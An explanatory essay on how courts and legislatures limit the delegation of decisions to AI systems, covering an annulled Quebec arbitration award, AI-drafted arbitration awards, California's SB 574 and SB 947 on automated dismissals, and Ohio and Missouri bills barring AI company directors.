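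In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* (2026), a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award because it found improper delegation to AI. The dispute was between an association of residential care providers and the province's public health agency. Quebec courts do not reconsider the merits of a dispute when they decide whether to annul an award, so the annulment doesn't mean that the result was wrong. The court annulled the award because the parties were entitled to a decision by the person they had agreed on. The ruling is a clear legal expression of the view that a good decision is not enough if the wrong party makes it.

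Annulling an arbitration award because the arbitrator used AI gives the losing party a reason to search it for signs of AI, and gives arbitrators a reason to hide their use of it. If arbitrators had to disclose, before the hearing, any use of AI, the parties could object while doing so would still take little time or money.

Arbitration bodies are starting to give AI systems a role in deciding disputes. The American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator in late 2025, starting with construction disputes decided on documents alone. The system analyzes the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs. The signature is supposed to provide accountability. Both parties have to choose the service, which removes the objection about consent, at least between companies that could easily have chosen a human arbitrator.

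Whether an AI system that drafts arbitration awards is an adviser or a decider depends on how the arbitrator uses the draft. Suppose a builder claims $100,000 for extra work and the system proposes $80,000. One arbitrator reads the documents first, arrives at $60,000, and then checks the draft for anything she missed. She is using the system as an adviser. Another reads the draft first, finds no obvious mistake and signs it, though he might have signed a $60,000 draft just as readily. In his case, the system decides and he reviews its decision. Someone reading the two awards might not be able to tell which method each arbitrator used.

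SB 574 seems to forbid an arbitrator from letting an AI system settle the amount and then only checking it. The parties' consent may not make this legal if the law bans all such delegation, rather than only delegation without permission. Such a ban would be hard to justify for two building companies with lawyers, who may reasonably prefer a cheap decision next month to an expensive one next year. It would be easier to justify for a customer who agreed to arbitration only by accepting a phone company's terms and had no idea that software would draft the result.

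### Workers whom software may not dismiss alone

California's SB 947 bars employers from disciplining or dismissing someone based solely on an automated decision, starting in July 2027. Employers can still use software to inform these decisions. For example, a delivery company can have software identify its slowest drivers, as long as the output is not the only basis for firing them.

The human-assistant test gives a different result here, since employers may generally delegate dismissals to a supervisor. The main objection is that a worker dismissed by software may have no accountable person who can hear that his van broke down on the day his deliveries were late and change the decision. Lack of consent also matters, because few people who need a job can bargain over how the company will fire them. Alien values matter little, if at all, since the rule would apply equally to a system with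 excellent values.

The law's effect depends on how California's courts interpret the word "solely". A manager could approve 300 dismissals in an afternoon without checking any of them. The European Union's highest court considered similar wording in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. Banks decided who got a loan, but the court held that producing the score could itself count as a solely automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. If California's courts follow that reading, the manager's approvals will not protect the company. Under a more literal reading, the law may mostly lead companies to employ people to approve automated decisions without checking them.

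### Companies that may not appoint a machine

Bills in Ohio and Missouri would close positions with much wider discretion to AI systems, by voiding any appointment of one as an officer or director of a company. Besides deciding individual cases, directors can choose the company's purpose, within the limits of its charter and the law. The bills would therefore close the grade at which a system sets the goals, and much of the grade below it.

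The Ohio and Missouri proposals are still bills. Ohio's legislature has until the end of 2026, when its two-year term ends, to pass its bill. Missouri's regular session ended in May, so a bill that had not passed by then would have to be reintroduced.

A law barring AI systems from serving as company directors would often change little. Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated, already requires every director to be a natural person. That rule also excludes other companies, so its purpose is presumably to ensure that there is someone to sue, question or disqualify, rather than to keep out minds with non-human values.

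Ohio's bill goes further by declaring that AI systems are not sentient. This is the closest any of these rules comes to objecting to AI systems because of what they are. But the case for the bill doesn't depend on this claim, since a sentient system with no money still couldn't compensate fraud victims.

Neither bill would stop a board from following an AI system's advice every time. A chief executive could ask the system each morning which factories to close and then close them. The system would hold the real authority even though she held it formally, and shareholders might never notice. But if the closures broke the law, she could not argue in court that the system had the authority to make the decision.
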